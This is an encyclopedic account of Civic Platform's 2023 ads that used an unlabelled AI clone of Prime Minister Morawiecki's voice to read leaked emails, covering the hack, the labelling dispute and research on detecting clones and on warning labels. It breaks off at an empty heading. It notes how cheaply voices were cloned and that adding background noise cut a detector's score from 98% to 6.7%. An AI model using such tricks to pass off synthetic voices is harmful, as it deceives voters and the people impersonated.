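# Civic Platform's 2023 campaign ads with an AI clone of Mateusz Morawiecki's voice

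## The 2023 election, the leaked emails and voice cloning

In August 2023 Civic Platform (Platforma Obywatelska, PO), then Poland's largest opposition party, published campaign videos in which an AI clone of Prime Minister Mateusz Morawiecki's voice read from leaked emails. The emails supposedly came from the private mailbox of Michał Dworczyk, Morawiecki's former chief of staff. The first video appeared on 24 August, about seven weeks before a parliamentary election. Neither the video nor the post carrying it disclosed that the voice was synthetic. The party said so in another post a few hours later, after criticism. Bialy (2023), in *The third week of election campaign in Poland (23-29 August 2023)*, described the videos as the first use of generative AI in Polish political advertising.

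The ads raise three separate questions: whether the emails were genuine, whether the voice was genuine, and whether anyone told the audience. The party acknowledged that the voice was artificial. The emails are harder to judge, and their history begins more than two years before the ads.

### The parties and the election

Morawiecki had been prime minister since 2017. His party, the national-conservative Law and Justice (Prawo i Sprawiedliwość, PiS), had been in power since 2015. Donald Tusk, who was prime minister from 2007 to 2014 and then president of the European Council, led the centrist Civic Platform. The party ran in the election as the main member of the Civic Coalition (KO) alliance.

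Law and Justice led a governing coalition called United Right, whose junior partners included the party of the justice minister, Zbigniew Ziobro. By 2023 Ziobro and Morawiecki were blaming each other in public. That May, Morawiecki conceded that the government's overhaul of the courts had not turned out well and blamed Ziobro's party. Ziobro replied that Morawiecki was to blame, according to Notes from Poland's *Opposition criticised for using AI-generated deepfake voice of PM* (2023). The ad of 24 August set Morawiecki's assurances of unity beside emails about the conflict with Ziobro.

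According to Bialy's summary, Law and Justice led most polls in late August with 33 to 37%, while Civic Coalition had 21 to 30% and three smaller parties had 6 to 12%. Law and Justice came first in the election on 15 October, with about 35% of the vote to Civic Coalition's 31%, but it had no majority and could not find a coalition partner. Tusk became prime minister in December 2023.

### The Dworczyk emails

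Dworczyk ran the chancellery, which organises the prime minister's work, and did some of his job from a private email account. On 4 June 2021 someone opened a Polish-language Telegram channel and began posting screenshots of emails and documents from the account. Hardly anyone noticed until 8 June, when the channel came to public attention through the Facebook page of Dworczyk's wife, which the hackers had also taken over. VSquare's *The Ghostwriter Scenario*, an investigation from the summer of 2021, reported that the channel was getting almost 90,000 views a day before Telegram restricted it for Polish users in mid-July.

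The leak then moved from Telegram to a website called Poufna Rozmowa ("Confidential Conversation"), where new messages kept appearing through 2022. The Internal Security Agency (ABW), Poland's domestic security service, had telecoms operators block the site. Siemoniak (2024), then the minister coordinating the special services, confirmed this to parliament.

The hackers got in by phishing. They sent messages that appeared to come from a trusted sender, such as the email provider, and led to a fake login page that captured the victim's password. In July 2021 the chancellery acknowledged at least five such attacks on Dworczyk's account. Two had succeeded, in September 2020 and May 2021. In April 2021 one of Dworczyk's associates warned the ABW and other security bodies that a document from their private correspondence had appeared on a hijacked Twitter account, but according to VSquare nobody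 looked into Dworczyk's mailbox until June.

On 22 June 2021, Poland's security services attributed the break-in to UNC1151, the American security company Mandiant's name for a group of hackers. In *Findings regarding hacker attacks* (2021), published by the Minister Coordinator of Special Services, they said they had reliable information linking the group to the Russian secret services. The attackers had targeted more than 4,000 Polish email accounts, over 100 of them belonging to people in public office, and the services had found several foreign logins to Dworczyk's mailbox. The services described the attack as part of "Ghostwriter", Mandiant's name for a campaign in which intruders broke into news sites, and later into politicians' social media accounts, to publish invented stories.

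Evidence from outside the government also links the attack on Dworczyk to UNC1151. VSquare found that the web domain used in the successful attack shared an internet address with one that Mandiant had already traced to the group. A Mandiant analyst, Marcin Siedlarz, later examined one of the phishing emails for VSquare and concluded that it came from an address the group had used in other confirmed attacks. It is less certain which state backed UNC1151. In November 2021 Mandiant connected the group to Belarus but did not rule out Russian involvement, and Morawiecki came to blame both countries. No public attribution has named the individual hackers. Do Rzeczy's *"Było kłamstwo, jest pozew". Dworczyk idzie do sądu z Tomczykiem* (2026) quotes Dworczyk's complaint that, five years on, prosecutors have no idea who committed the crime.

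Dworczyk admitted early on that he had used a private mailbox for correspondence, but maintained that this broke no rules and that, to his knowledge, the mailbox held no classified information. Civic Platform submitted a no-confidence motion in June 2021, which the Law and Justice majority voted down, Notes from Poland (2021) reported. Dworczyk announced his resignation as chief of staff in September 2022, citing personal reasons and a feeling that he could no longer work as effectively, according to Associated Press (2022). He stayed in the cabinet as a minister without portfolio.

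The criminal case against Dworczyk took shape mostly after the change of government. Prosecutors had opened an investigation in February 2023, while Law and Justice still governed, into whether emails from a military adviser to Dworczyk contained secret information. In July 2024 the deputy justice minister, Myrcha (2024), told parliament that prosecutors had secured the mailbox's contents and that the messages included documents with classified information. Somebody had also deleted part of the official correspondence after the hacking investigation began. Dworczyk called the deletion story a fabrication and said the ABW had promptly received a complete copy of the mailbox, as TVN24's *Prosecutor general wants to lift opposition MP's immunity over email scandal* reported.

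By then Dworczyk had won a seat in the European Parliament, which gave him immunity from prosecution. The prosecutor general, Adam Bodnar, asked the parliament in August 2024 to lift that immunity, and it did so on 7 October 2025. Dworczyk called the accusations absurd and accused Tusk's government of "political repression", according to Notes from Poland (2025).

On 11 March 2026, Warsaw prosecutors announced an indictment of Dworczyk on two counts (Notes from Poland, 2026). He is charged with failing to carry out his official duties, which carries up to three years in prison, for conducting government correspondence from an uncertified, unsecured account between 2017 and 2021. He is also charged with obstructing criminal proceedings, which carries up to five years. Prosecutors allege that he had someone permanently delete messages that could have helped to identify the hacker. He denies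 both charges.

Rzeczpospolita's *Sąd powiedział wiceministrowi, co ma przypiąć na swoim profilu na X* (2026) reported that the criminal case was still under way in mid-October 2026 but gave no trial date. Wirtualna Polska's *Pokłosie afery. Dworczyk przegrał cztery razy w sądzie* (2026) reported that in late April 2026 Dworczyk lost four cases in an administrative court over the withdrawal of his security clearances, and that he could still appeal. Dworczyk has also brought a civil suit against Cezary Tomczyk, a deputy defence minister, who had said on the radio that Dworczyk sent classified information from the account. As an interim measure that does not decide who is right, the court ordered Tomczyk to keep a notice of the lawsuit pinned to his X profile until the case ends.

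### The dispute over authenticity

Officials in the Law and Justice government said that some of the published material was fake, some doctored and some genuine, and never claimed that the whole leak was invented. They declined to say which items were which. The government's spokesman, Piotr Müller, said in June 2021 that it would not comment on every item because a disinformation campaign relies on mixing truth with falsehood.

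This produced some odd answers. In one leaked email, Dworczyk appeared to advise against using the army during the abortion protests of October 2020. Müller told reporters that no proposal to use the army had existed, then refused to say whether the email was real, according to TVN24's *Polish govt spokesman says plan to use army to quell protests* (2021). In July 2022 another message appeared to show Dworczyk telling Morawiecki that he had discussed pending cases with the head of the constitutional court. Müller said all contacts with the court were on the public record, which implied that the message was fake. A deputy prime minister, Henryk Kowalczyk, said it was normal for the prime minister's office to ask what a ruling would cost, as Notes from Poland (2022) reported. Morawiecki spoke of a Russian provocation but did not directly call the emails false, according to iNFOnews.ca's *Polish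 PM claims Russia hacked, tweaked, leaked govt emails*.

However, several people who had sent or received particular messages said publicly that those messages were real. TVN24's *Poland's PM Morawiecki calls email leak scandal a Russian provocation* (2022) reported that, a year into the leak, those in charge had not produced one example of a fake. Unofficial sources close to the chancellery told VSquare in 2021 that most of the items on the Polish-language channel were original. Some messages also matched outside events. One purported email from September 2018 contained a request for the head of state television to have the station attack a court that had ruled against Morawiecki. The station's news programmes then used many of the points in the email. A television news chief among the addressees said he knew of no such email and suggested that it had gone to spam or was "simply a fake",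 according to Notes from Poland's *Polish PM's advisor asked state TV to attack court* (2022).

This evidence makes it likely that most of the Polish-language cache was authentic, especially since the government had a strong motive to expose a forgery and never did. But there was reason to expect some forgeries, because a separate Russian-language Telegram channel, active since February 2021, carried several documents that someone had altered to look more official. John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab, a research group that studies such operations, has described how "tainted leaks" hide a few forgeries among real stolen papers, which make the forgeries credible. Confirming one message is therefore only weak evidence that another is authentic. VSquare noted that after the 2016 hack of Hillary Clinton's campaign, it took a year for anyone to identify the doctored emails.

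Opposition politicians tended to treat the leaked emails as confirmed. When prosecutors opened their investigation in early 2023, Tomczyk, then an opposition MP, declared that the Dworczyk emails were now officially real. Notes from Poland (2023) pointed out that the authorities still refused to confirm or deny any of them. Michał Wypij, who was preparing to run on Civic Coalition's list, defended the voice-clone ads in an interview for Wirtualna Polska's *Niebezpieczny precedens?* by saying that the emails "were confirmed". Some emails in the cache had been, but Notes from Poland, reporting on the first ad, still described its excerpts as "purportedly" from Dworczyk's inbox.

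The charges of March 2026 do not settle whether the leaked emails are authentic. To convict Dworczyk of neglecting official duties, a court has to find that he used an unsecured private account for state business, which the mailbox itself can show. To convict him of obstruction, it has to find that he ordered deletions. Neither finding depends on whether the screenshots an anonymous channel posted match, word for word, what Morawiecki or Dworczyk wrote. Prosecutors also work from the contents they secured, while the public knows the emails from the hackers' version. Comparing the two could authenticate the passages in the ads, unless those messages were among the ones deleted. The people who wrote or received them could also confirm them. The case prosecutors have made public includes no such comparison, and the emails in the ads remain formally unverified, though probably genuine.

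### How a voice clone worked in 2023

A voice clone is synthetic speech that software makes to sound like a particular person. It is one kind of deepfake, a broader word for images, sound or video that AI has made or altered to resemble real people or events and that an audience could wrongly take as authentic. (European law has its own definition, which matters for the rules on labels.)

Voice cloning starts with a recording of the person speaking. For a prime minister, recordings are easy to find because hours of speeches and press conferences are online. The software already contains a general speech model, trained on many other voices, that turns text into sound. It identifies the speaker's distinguishing features in the recording, such as timbre, pitch, accent and rhythm, and stores them as numbers that steer the model. The user then types a text, and the model generates audio of it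 in the speaker's voice. This audio is new, not spliced from old recordings, so the person need never have said any of the words.

Voice-cloning software takes the text and the voice as separate inputs, so a clone sounds equally convincing whether the email it reads is authentic or invented. Recognising Morawiecki's voice therefore doesn't help a listener judge whether he wrote the words.

By 2023 voice cloning was cheap. *Deepfake Audio as a Disinformation Tool*, a guide by the Polish fact-checking site Fakenews.pl, described how users of ElevenLabs, a popular commercial service, uploaded a five-minute voice sample and typed the text they wanted spoken. The first month cost less than one US dollar. Fakenews.pl also made a synthetic recording with ElevenLabs and ran it through the company's own detector, which gave a 98% probability that it was AI-generated. That figure fell to 6.7% after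 the site spent two minutes adding birdsong and traffic noise. The test covered only one recording and one early detector, but it shows how little viewers in 2023 could rely on software to spot an unlabelled clone.

The press coverage does not identify the tool Civic Platform used. Fakenews.pl discusses the Morawiecki ad and ElevenLabs in the same article but does not connect them. Its figures therefore show what a clone could cost at the time, but not what the party paid or how long a sample it used.

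## The published record: the ads, the missing label and the dispute

### The ad of 24 August

Civic Platform posted its first ad on X, formerly Twitter, at 07:30 Warsaw time, judging by the post ID in the link that Fakenews.pl gives for the ad. X builds the time of posting into each post's ID.

The video opens by naming the governing coalition: "They call themselves the United Right". The script adds that viewers probably know how things really are, then turns to the prime minister with the words "Listen for yourselves." Notes from Poland (2023) translated this introduction the next day. The video then alternates between genuine footage of Morawiecki praising the unity of his camp and the clone of his voice reading passages from the leaked emails. Brussels Signal's *Row over deepfake of Polish PM in opposition-party broadcast* identified the footage as coming from his speeches in parliament,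 and according to Fakenews.pl he describes the United Right in it as "rock solid". The email passages deal with bitter tensions inside the coalition, especially with Ziobro, whose disloyalty is their main theme in Fakenews.pl's summary.

Campaigns have long set a politician's public assurances beside his private complaints, and the party could have done this without a voice clone by showing the emails on screen in silence or having an actor read them. With the clone, viewers seemed to hear Morawiecki contradict himself. The editing helped, because viewers heard a real clip of his voice shortly before each imitation. Fakenews.pl called the imitation "confusingly similar" to the original.

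The ad also presents the emails as Morawiecki's own words. Brussels Signal wrote that hackers had taken them from his account, but the mailbox was Dworczyk's. A mailbox holds messages from many people, so Morawiecki did not necessarily write every email found there. Attributing a passage to him requires the sender's name on that message and confidence that nobody altered it. Most people who argued about the ad, on either side, assumed he had written the emails.

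### The wording and place of the label

Neither the video nor the post that carried it mentioned AI. At 13:10, five hours and forty minutes after the ad appeared, the party published another post saying "Lektor wygenerowany przez AI" ("voiceover generated by AI"), but the video still carried no notice. According to Fakenews.pl, a wave of criticism had forced the clarification. Anyone who watched the ad that morning and did not return to the party's account could have missed it.

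The wording was also vague. In Polish a *lektor* is someone who reads a text aloud. The best-known kind reads the translated dialogue over foreign films on Polish television, and nobody mistakes that single voice for the actors'. The label therefore disclosed that software had produced a narrator, but not that the narrator was an imitation of the prime minister. Someone who thought the email passages were recordings of Morawiecki could read those four words and still think so, assuming that "lektor" referred to the ad's introduction. A notice that Morawiecki had never recorded the passages would have prevented that misunderstanding.

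The party posted the next ad at 08:05 on 25 August. It asked whether a single email could get someone a job in a ministry, invited people to listen to how careers are made in "the PiS state", and called the video another episode in a series, #MailePrawdy ("Emails of Truth"). This time the original post included the label, in square brackets and with the same wording as the day before, but Notes from Poland reported that the video again had none.

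After the party moved the label into the original post, people who came across the ad on the party's account or through a repost on X could see the label. People who received the video file through a messaging app, or saw a copy uploaded elsewhere, still got the clone without it. In the same few lines of the 25 August post, the party disclosed that the voice was artificial and used a hashtag that presented the words of the emails as "truth".

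Civic Platform could easily have labelled its ads more clearly. Fakenews.pl describes a video from the same autumn in which the Polish YouTuber Konopskyy used a clone of another YouTuber's voice to illustrate a scandal he was helping to expose. The site says he stated "clearly and legibly" that AI had generated the voices.

Civic Platform also imitated the voice of Daniel Obajtek, then chief executive of the state-controlled energy company Orlen. Bialy, writing on 29 August, already referred to the cloned voices of Law and Justice politicians in the plural. Obajtek was not running for parliament, so the party was no longer imitating only its electoral opponents. The labelling of these ads is less well documented. Fakenews.pl wrote that the party was more open about AI in its later ads, but the example it linked to was the post of 25 August.

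### The critics

Much of the criticism concerned disclosure. Aleksandra Przegalińska, a professor at Kozminski University in Warsaw who specialises in new technologies, wrote that anyone who publishes a voice clone should mark it "in the post itself". Demagog, a Polish fact-checking organisation, appealed to every party to mark all AI-generated content clearly. It added that a "note in the subsequent tweet is not enough". Demagog based its appeal on the principles of the European Union's AI Act, which it described as recently adopted, although negotiations were still under way.

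The ad of 25 August was an improvement by Przegalińska's standard, since the notice appeared where she had asked for it and her wording did not require one inside the video. Demagog's demand is harder to apply because "content" could mean the post or the video. But Brussels Signal reported that Demagog was concerned about misinformation spreading during an election. A label inside the video would have addressed that concern much better, because a video can spread without its post.

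Marcel Kiełtyk, one of Demagog's experts, argued that if a cloned politician announced controversial decisions during a war or a natural disaster, the result would be "a recipe for chaos". Błażej Poboży, a deputy interior minister in the Law and Justice government, said on the television channel Polsat that campaigns might create false statements and have them spoken in a voice very like a politician's. He said this could serve for "various provocations in the future".

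Both men were describing invented statements, but the clone in Civic Platform's ad read from emails that had been circulating before the campaign and were probably genuine. Their scenarios are better understood as warnings about precedent, because once a major party has used an unlabelled clone to read real text, the next campaign can use the same method with made-up text. Poboży was in an awkward position to warn about false statements, since his own government was refusing to say which of the leaked emails were false.

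Morawiecki replied on 26 August. OECD's *Polish Political Party Uses AI-Generated Deepfake Voice of Prime Minister*, an entry in an index of AI incidents, collects headlines from that day. The news site wPolityce quoted him as saying that the party "is forging my voice" and "deceiving Poles". The business site wnp.pl reported that he called the ad "fraud and propaganda", and Onet reported that he had expected something of the kind. He was right that the voice was forged. He doesn't deny writing the emails in any of the quoted phrases, though headlines are short and he may have said more about them in his full reply.

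Łukasz Olejnik, a cybersecurity specialist, told Polish media that the party was "shooting itself in the foot" with the ad, according to Brussels Signal. But he saw no point in demonising the practice, since the EU was going to permit it if the material was clearly marked. Until then, he said, people could only report such ads to the platform's moderators.

There is a good case for Olejnik's judgement about tactics. The party wanted voters to talk about the rift between Morawiecki and Ziobro, but within hours journalists were asking about the voice instead. The ad also gave the government an actual fake to point to, when it had never produced one from the leak. Morawiecki could truthfully say that his opponents were circulating words he had never spoken, without having to discuss whether he had written them.

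Bialy found it "rather troubling" that the main opposition party was using emails that hackers, presumably Russian ones, had leaked to meddle in Polish politics. His objection would have applied even if the ad had been clearly labelled, a human narrator had read the emails, and every email had been proven authentic. Genuine material can serve a foreign operation very well because it does more damage than a fabrication that somebody can disprove.

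The usual defence of using the hacked emails is that voters have an interest in knowing how their government works, however the information came out, and that the emails had been public for up to two years. Polish journalists had reported on them throughout. This defence is stronger for a newspaper, which can check a message with the people who sent or received it and tell readers what remains uncertain. Civic Platform picked out passages that helped its campaign and published them as "truth". This gave the hackers' material the backing of a major party just before an election, though the party had not created the leak.

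### The defence

Borys Budka, a senior Civic Platform politician, called the ad a "very good idea". When Polsat asked him why the party had not told viewers about the artificial voice, he replied that "there is no need because we show the emails".

This answer is reasonable for some viewers. Anyone who had followed the Dworczyk affair knew that the leak consisted of written messages. A viewer who knew this and saw an email on screen could work out that Morawiecki probably hadn't recorded himself reading his private correspondence. They would then understand the voice as a device, much like an actor's reading in a documentary.

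For anyone else, the text on screen shows only where the words supposedly come from, not who or what is speaking them. Television news routinely puts words on screen while it plays a phone call or a covert recording, and Polish viewers were used to covert recordings. In 2014 the weekly *Wprost* had published secret recordings of ministers from Tusk's government talking in Warsaw restaurants. A viewer who only half remembered the email affair could easily suppose that somebody had now caught Morawiecki on tape. People who listened without watching closely would have missed even the text.

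Budka went further on 25 August, when a headline from the radio station TOK FM quoted him as saying that AI was "more truthful than the prime minister". The joke sums up the party's case that the emails revealed what Morawiecki really thought and his speeches did not. But it is a claim about the words, and doesn't address the use of a cloned voice. Even if every email was genuine and every speech insincere, viewers still heard what sounded like a recording of something that never took place.

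Michał Wypij, a former MP for Porozumienie, which belonged to the United Right until 2021, more fully defended the ads on the grounds that the words were genuine. In an interview with Wirtualna Polska, he accepted that society would have to set limits on the use of such technology in campaigns, but he did not think these ads had crossed any. He said that the words were Morawiecki's own, that nobody had taken them out of context, and that the technology had only been used to remind Poles of them. The contents of the emails bothered him more than the use of an AI voice.

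If Wypij was right about the authorship, the ad avoided the main harm people fear from political deepfakes, which is attributing to someone an opinion he never expressed. That is an important point in the party's favour. Quoting an opponent's real words against him is fair, and when newspapers print leaked messages, this is not considered forgery.

A voice also conveys tone, though. People write emails quickly, and a reader often cannot tell whether a line is angry, weary or ironic. The clone had to read each line in some tone, which came from the software and whoever operated it. Morawiecki may have written a sentence about Ziobro without ever saying it aloud, let alone in the tone viewers heard.

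The voice was also relevant to the dispute over authenticity. A recording of Morawiecki speaking the same sentences would have been strong evidence that he had written them, and viewers who took the clone for a recording would have thought they were hearing that evidence. The defence that the words were genuine therefore relies on a disputed claim that the unlabelled voice appeared to prove.

Wypij's claim about context is disputed too. The European Federation of Journalists' *The use of AI in electoral campaigns and its danger for democracy* accepted that Morawiecki had written the sentences but said that the party had taken them out of context. It gave no example of a passage whose meaning changed, and Wypij offered nothing to show that the excerpts were fair. Comparing each excerpt with the complete email and the messages around it would settle the dispute. A short ad that jumps between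 speeches and emails leaves a great deal out, but that alone does not make the quotations misleading. An omitted line in which Morawiecki qualified or withdrew his complaint would count against the party.

### What the party and X did afterwards

Civic Platform acknowledged the AI voice but kept defending the ad. Budka had said that no notice was needed, but from 25 August the party was putting one in its post, which was a practical concession. Its politicians did not treat the label as an admission of wrongdoing. Budka made his remark about truthful AI on the same day that the party published its next cloned-voice video.

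The coverage includes no apology from the party and no comment from Tusk on the ads. There is also no sign that the party withdrew the video, since Fakenews.pl was still linking to the original post, the clarification and the labelled ad in mid-November, a month after the election. In an article that criticised X for leaving a faked recording of the British opposition leader Keir Starmer online without a warning, Fakenews.pl mentioned no action by the platform against the Polish ads, so X probably took none.

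An MP from the governing coalition responded to the ads with a video in which a clone of Tusk's voice confessed to being a fraud. A *Wprost* headline cited in *Deepfake Technology in the Parliamentary Campaign in Poland in 2023* (2024) identifies the MP as a member of Solidarna Polska, an earlier name for Ziobro's party, and also mentions generated voices of criminals. The video was amateurish and attracted almost no attention.

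The Tusk clip replied to Civic Platform's ad with the same technique, but the coalition MP invented the confession in it. Civic Platform could cite an email as the source of the words its clone of Morawiecki read out, and critics could dispute whether the email was authentic and fairly quoted. But a party leader cheerfully admitting to fraud is so implausible that many listeners would have recognised the Tusk clip as mockery without a label. Morawiecki complaining about Ziobro was believable, so a clear label was more necessary in Civic Platform's ad, even though its words were probably real.

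## Comparative studies and experiments: reach, deception and labels

### Reach and effect on the vote

Civic Platform's cloned-voice ads drew tens of thousands of interactions on social media but gained little recognition in Poland, according to a review of deepfakes in election campaigns in 11 countries in 2023. The researchers attributed the weak response mainly to critical media coverage and the ads' unsensational content. Interactions are a poor measure of audience, because most people who watch a video never react to it, and some of those who reacted to the ads probably did so to complain. Still, the number of interactions was small for an election in which more than 21 million people voted.

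In December 2023 the researchers searched Google for "deepfake" together with "election", then with the names of individual countries, and picked out the relevant reports by hand. They searched first in English and added local coverage where they could. They acknowledged that their sample was not representative, and that they could have missed cases covered only by local media and clips that circulated in closed groups. Since a deepfake generally had to make the news to enter the sample, the review is more useful for comparing the Polish ads with other publicised cases than for estimating how common such material was.

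The researchers thought deepfakes might have affected the election in only two countries, Turkey and Slovakia, and did not think they decided the result in either. In Turkey, Muharrem İnce, a presidential candidate with about 5% support, withdrew after pornographic material that the researchers classed as a deepfake circulated online. They saw nothing comparable in Poland.

*Deepfake Technology in the Parliamentary Campaign in Poland in 2023* came to a similar conclusion. It identified several deepfakes in the campaign, some satirical and others meant to disinform or disparage, and credited quick reactions by journalists and fact-checkers with minimising the deepfakes' potential to mislead.

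Neither study could measure an effect on votes. That would require data on how comparable groups of voters voted with and without seeing the ads, which collections of press reports don't contain. The claim that quick reactions limited the damage is plausible but also untested, since nobody knows what would have happened without them. The coverage may have helped Civic Platform, because journalists who explained that the voice was fake also told their audiences about the emails.

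Polls cannot settle the matter either, because seven weeks of campaigning separated the late-August polls from the October election, in which Civic Coalition did slightly better. Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025), in *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*, described a similar problem after the 2024 American election, where limited data and poor disclosure about political ads ruled out firm conclusions.

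### Other ads that voiced written words

An American ad had used the same method about five weeks earlier. In July 2023 Never Back Down, a group supporting Ron DeSantis for the Republican presidential nomination, used a clone of Donald Trump's voice to read one of Trump's social media posts. As in Poland, a rival's camp openly sponsored the ad, the target had written the words but not spoken them, and the ad apparently carried no AI label. It appeared about six months before the first Republican contest and had at least 60,000 views on YouTube.

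The important difference is the source of the words. Trump had published the post under his own name, so anyone could check it, and only the voice and the missing label were open to dispute. Civic Platform took its text from hacked emails that the government would neither confirm nor deny.

The Slovak case was far more dangerous. Two days before the election of 30 September 2023, a recording appeared in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal Progressive Slovakia party, seemed to discuss rigging the vote with Monika Tódová, a journalist at *Denník N*, by buying votes from the Roma minority. The conversation was invented, and the recording had no named sponsor and no label. It was harder to rebut because it came out during a 48-hour moratorium on campaigning and political reporting. Šimečka's party lost to Smer by about five points, but most polls had already predicted a Smer victory,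 so it is unclear from the result whether the recording mattered.

Morawiecki, by contrast, knew who had made the ad, answered it within two days and had seven weeks left to campaign. The Polish ads are therefore weak evidence about last-minute fabrications. They are more comparable to the Trump ad and several later American ads based on a politician's real words.

On 17 October 2025 the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), the campaign arm of Senate Republicans, published a 30-second video with an AI-generated Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate. Schumer had said "every day gets better for us" in a print interview with Punchbowl News about the government shutdown. In the video, the AI-generated Schumer said the line repeatedly and grinned, according to NPR's *A GOP attack ad deepfakes Chuck Schumer with AI* (2025). The video carried an AI disclaimer on both YouTube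 and X (Associated Press, 2025), which NOTUS described as a small watermark in the bottom right corner.

Unlike Civic Platform's label, this one was in the video itself. The words were also better sourced, since Schumer had given the interview openly. But the committee added the grin and the repetition, which made a remark about political advantage look like a celebration of the shutdown. The label identified the footage as synthetic, but viewers could not tell from it which parts of the performance had no basis in the interview.

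The NRSC went further in March 2026 with an 85-second ad against James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas. An AI version of Talarico read his old social media posts, which a narrator introduced as a "dramatic reading". Between the posts it made admiring comments such as "So true, so true" and "Should have been a preacher", according to the NRSC's published transcript. CNN's Dale pointed out in *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico as phony videos proliferate* that there is no evidence Talarico ever made these comments. A source familiar with the committee's thinking told Dale that the ad used "Talarico's real words" but would not comment on the additions.

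The words "AI GENERATED" stayed on screen for almost the whole ad, mostly in small, faint letters. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Dale that he had not noticed them when he first watched it. If an expert can miss such a label, many people scrolling on a phone will too.

By September 2026, Ken Paxton, Talarico's Republican opponent, had released an ad in which a synthetic Talarico delivered a speech assembled from remarks about God, Christianity and biological sex. Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) reported that the remarks were real, but that the ad changed some of the wording and removed some context. The ad opened with the line "In the beginning, God was nonbinary", according to The Advocate. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Axios that Paxton would probably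 have done better to present the quotes on their own. Olejnik had made much the same tactical criticism of Civic Platform three years earlier.

Wypij defended the Polish ads on the grounds that the words were the politician's own. That defence applies fully to the Trump ad, mostly to the first Talarico ad and only loosely to Paxton's. Civic Platform's ads are closer to the Trump ad in this respect, because nobody has shown that the party added or rewrote a sentence.

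### Whether listeners can hear the difference

Several disputes over the Polish ads depend on whether viewers could have recognised the clone without help. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Barrington, Cooper and Farid tested how well people recognise cloned voices, using ElevenLabs clones of 220 American speakers and 604 listeners in two groups.

The 304 listeners in the first group heard two clips in a row and judged whether the same person was speaking. Nobody told them that some voices might be artificial. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the median listener answered "same person" 83% of the time. For two real clips of one speaker the figure was 100%, and for two different people with similar voices it was 11%. The 300 listeners in the second group knew that some clips were fake and judged them one at a time.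 They correctly identified clones 61% of the time and real voices 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The first task is a good match for Civic Platform's ad, which alternated genuine clips of Morawiecki with the clone and did not warn anyone. However, the study's speakers were strangers to the listeners, while most Polish adults had heard Morawiecki often, and familiarity may help people recognize a fake. Barrington and colleagues noted that in an experiment by Groh, Sankaranarayanan and others (2024), people told real political speeches from fabricated ones with at least 80% accuracy, but did worse with audio alone. Unlike most people watching a campaign video, those participants were looking for fakes.

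Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found even less ability to hear the difference. They played 50 British listeners 40 human voices and 40 clones, each made from about four minutes of speech. The listeners judged the clones to be human 58% of the time and the real voices 62%. The researchers also calculated d′, a measure of how well listeners distinguish the two kinds of voice, where zero means they cannot. The average was 0.10, which was not statistically different from zero, and a second experiment with 50 new listeners gave 0.13. The researchers had removed breaths, noise and obvious glitches from all the recordings, which probably made the task harder, but a campaign would also clean up its audio.

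Both teams used English voices, and Lavan and colleagues ran their tests in October 2024, more than a year after the Polish ads. Cloning software may have been worse in Polish in August 2023. Even so, people who watched the ad on the first morning may not have been able to hear that the voice was fake. Until the party's clarification early that afternoon, they had to rely on how the voice sounded, their knowledge of the email affair or someone else's warning.

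### Whether a label undoes the influence

Telling viewers that a video is fake reduces its influence but does not remove it. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants. In the first two, people watched a fictional local official apparently admit to taking a bribe. Some first read a warning that this particular video was a deepfake. A control group saw a version in which background noise covered the incriminating words. Everyone then rated the official's guilt on a scale from −3 to +3.

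In the second experiment, the average rating was 2.14 among people who saw the deepfake without a warning, 0.62 among those who read the specific warning and −0.29 in the control group. The warning removed well over half of the video's effect, but 47% of those who received it still judged the official guilty and cited the video as a reason, compared with 86% of those without a warning. The third experiment, in which a vegan influencer confessed to eating meat, produced a similar drop, from 88% to 56%. Many participants relied on the confession even though they said they knew the video was fake.

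The groups in the second experiment had only 34 to 48 people each. The story was also fictional, and some participants may have reasoned that a confession counts as evidence within it, just as a film audience holds a character responsible for a crime on screen. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledged that they could not rule this out.

A more important difference is that the cloned voice in the Polish ads read from emails that were probably genuine. A fabricated confession is no evidence of guilt, so anyone who still relies on it after a warning is making a mistake. But someone who learned that Morawiecki's voice was fake could reasonably go on believing that he had complained about Ziobro. The ads' continued influence on that person would be an error only if it came from the false impression that he had said the words aloud, or if the emails were forged.

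The warnings in these experiments also came before the video, when they were most likely to work. Civic Platform's first notice came hours after its ad, in a separate post. The closest evidence on late notices is *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026), by Michael Hameleers and three colleagues. They showed more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands either genuine or manipulated political speeches. In the fake videos, Nancy Pelosi sympathised with those who had stormed the US Capitol, and the Dutch Christian Democrat Sybrand Buma gave an extremist speech against immigrants. Some participants read a fact-check straight after watching.

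*Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) found that a fact-check made people less likely to believe a deepfake video but did not repair the damage to the politician's reputation. Most of the damage had faded by the end of the week-long study. If the Polish ads worked in the same way, any harm they did to Morawiecki's image in August would have largely disappeared before October. This inference is loose because the study's fake statements were wildly out of character, while Morawiecki's emails were believable.

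Even this study tested a late label under more favourable conditions than those in Poland. Participants who received the correction got it immediately, and it refuted the false statements point by point. Civic Platform's follow-up post was easy to miss and did not address whether the emails were real. None of these experiments was a direct test, which would show everyone the unlabelled ad, disclose the clone to a random half several hours later, and count how many of them noticed.

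It is also unclear how much the cloned voice added to the words. An Irish experiment reported by PsyPost presented fabricated stories about politicians as audio, video with text, or text alone. The deepfakes could fool people, but not clearly more often than text alone. Showing the emails on screen might have worked almost as well for Civic Platform.

Labels on written arguments appear to matter even less. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found no significant difference in persuasiveness between policy messages labelled as AI-written and those labelled as human-written, although nearly 95% of participants given a label believed it. Those labels concerned who wrote an argument, so the result is a poor guide to a video whose argument depends on a particular man having said or written something.

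### What a label costs the sponsor

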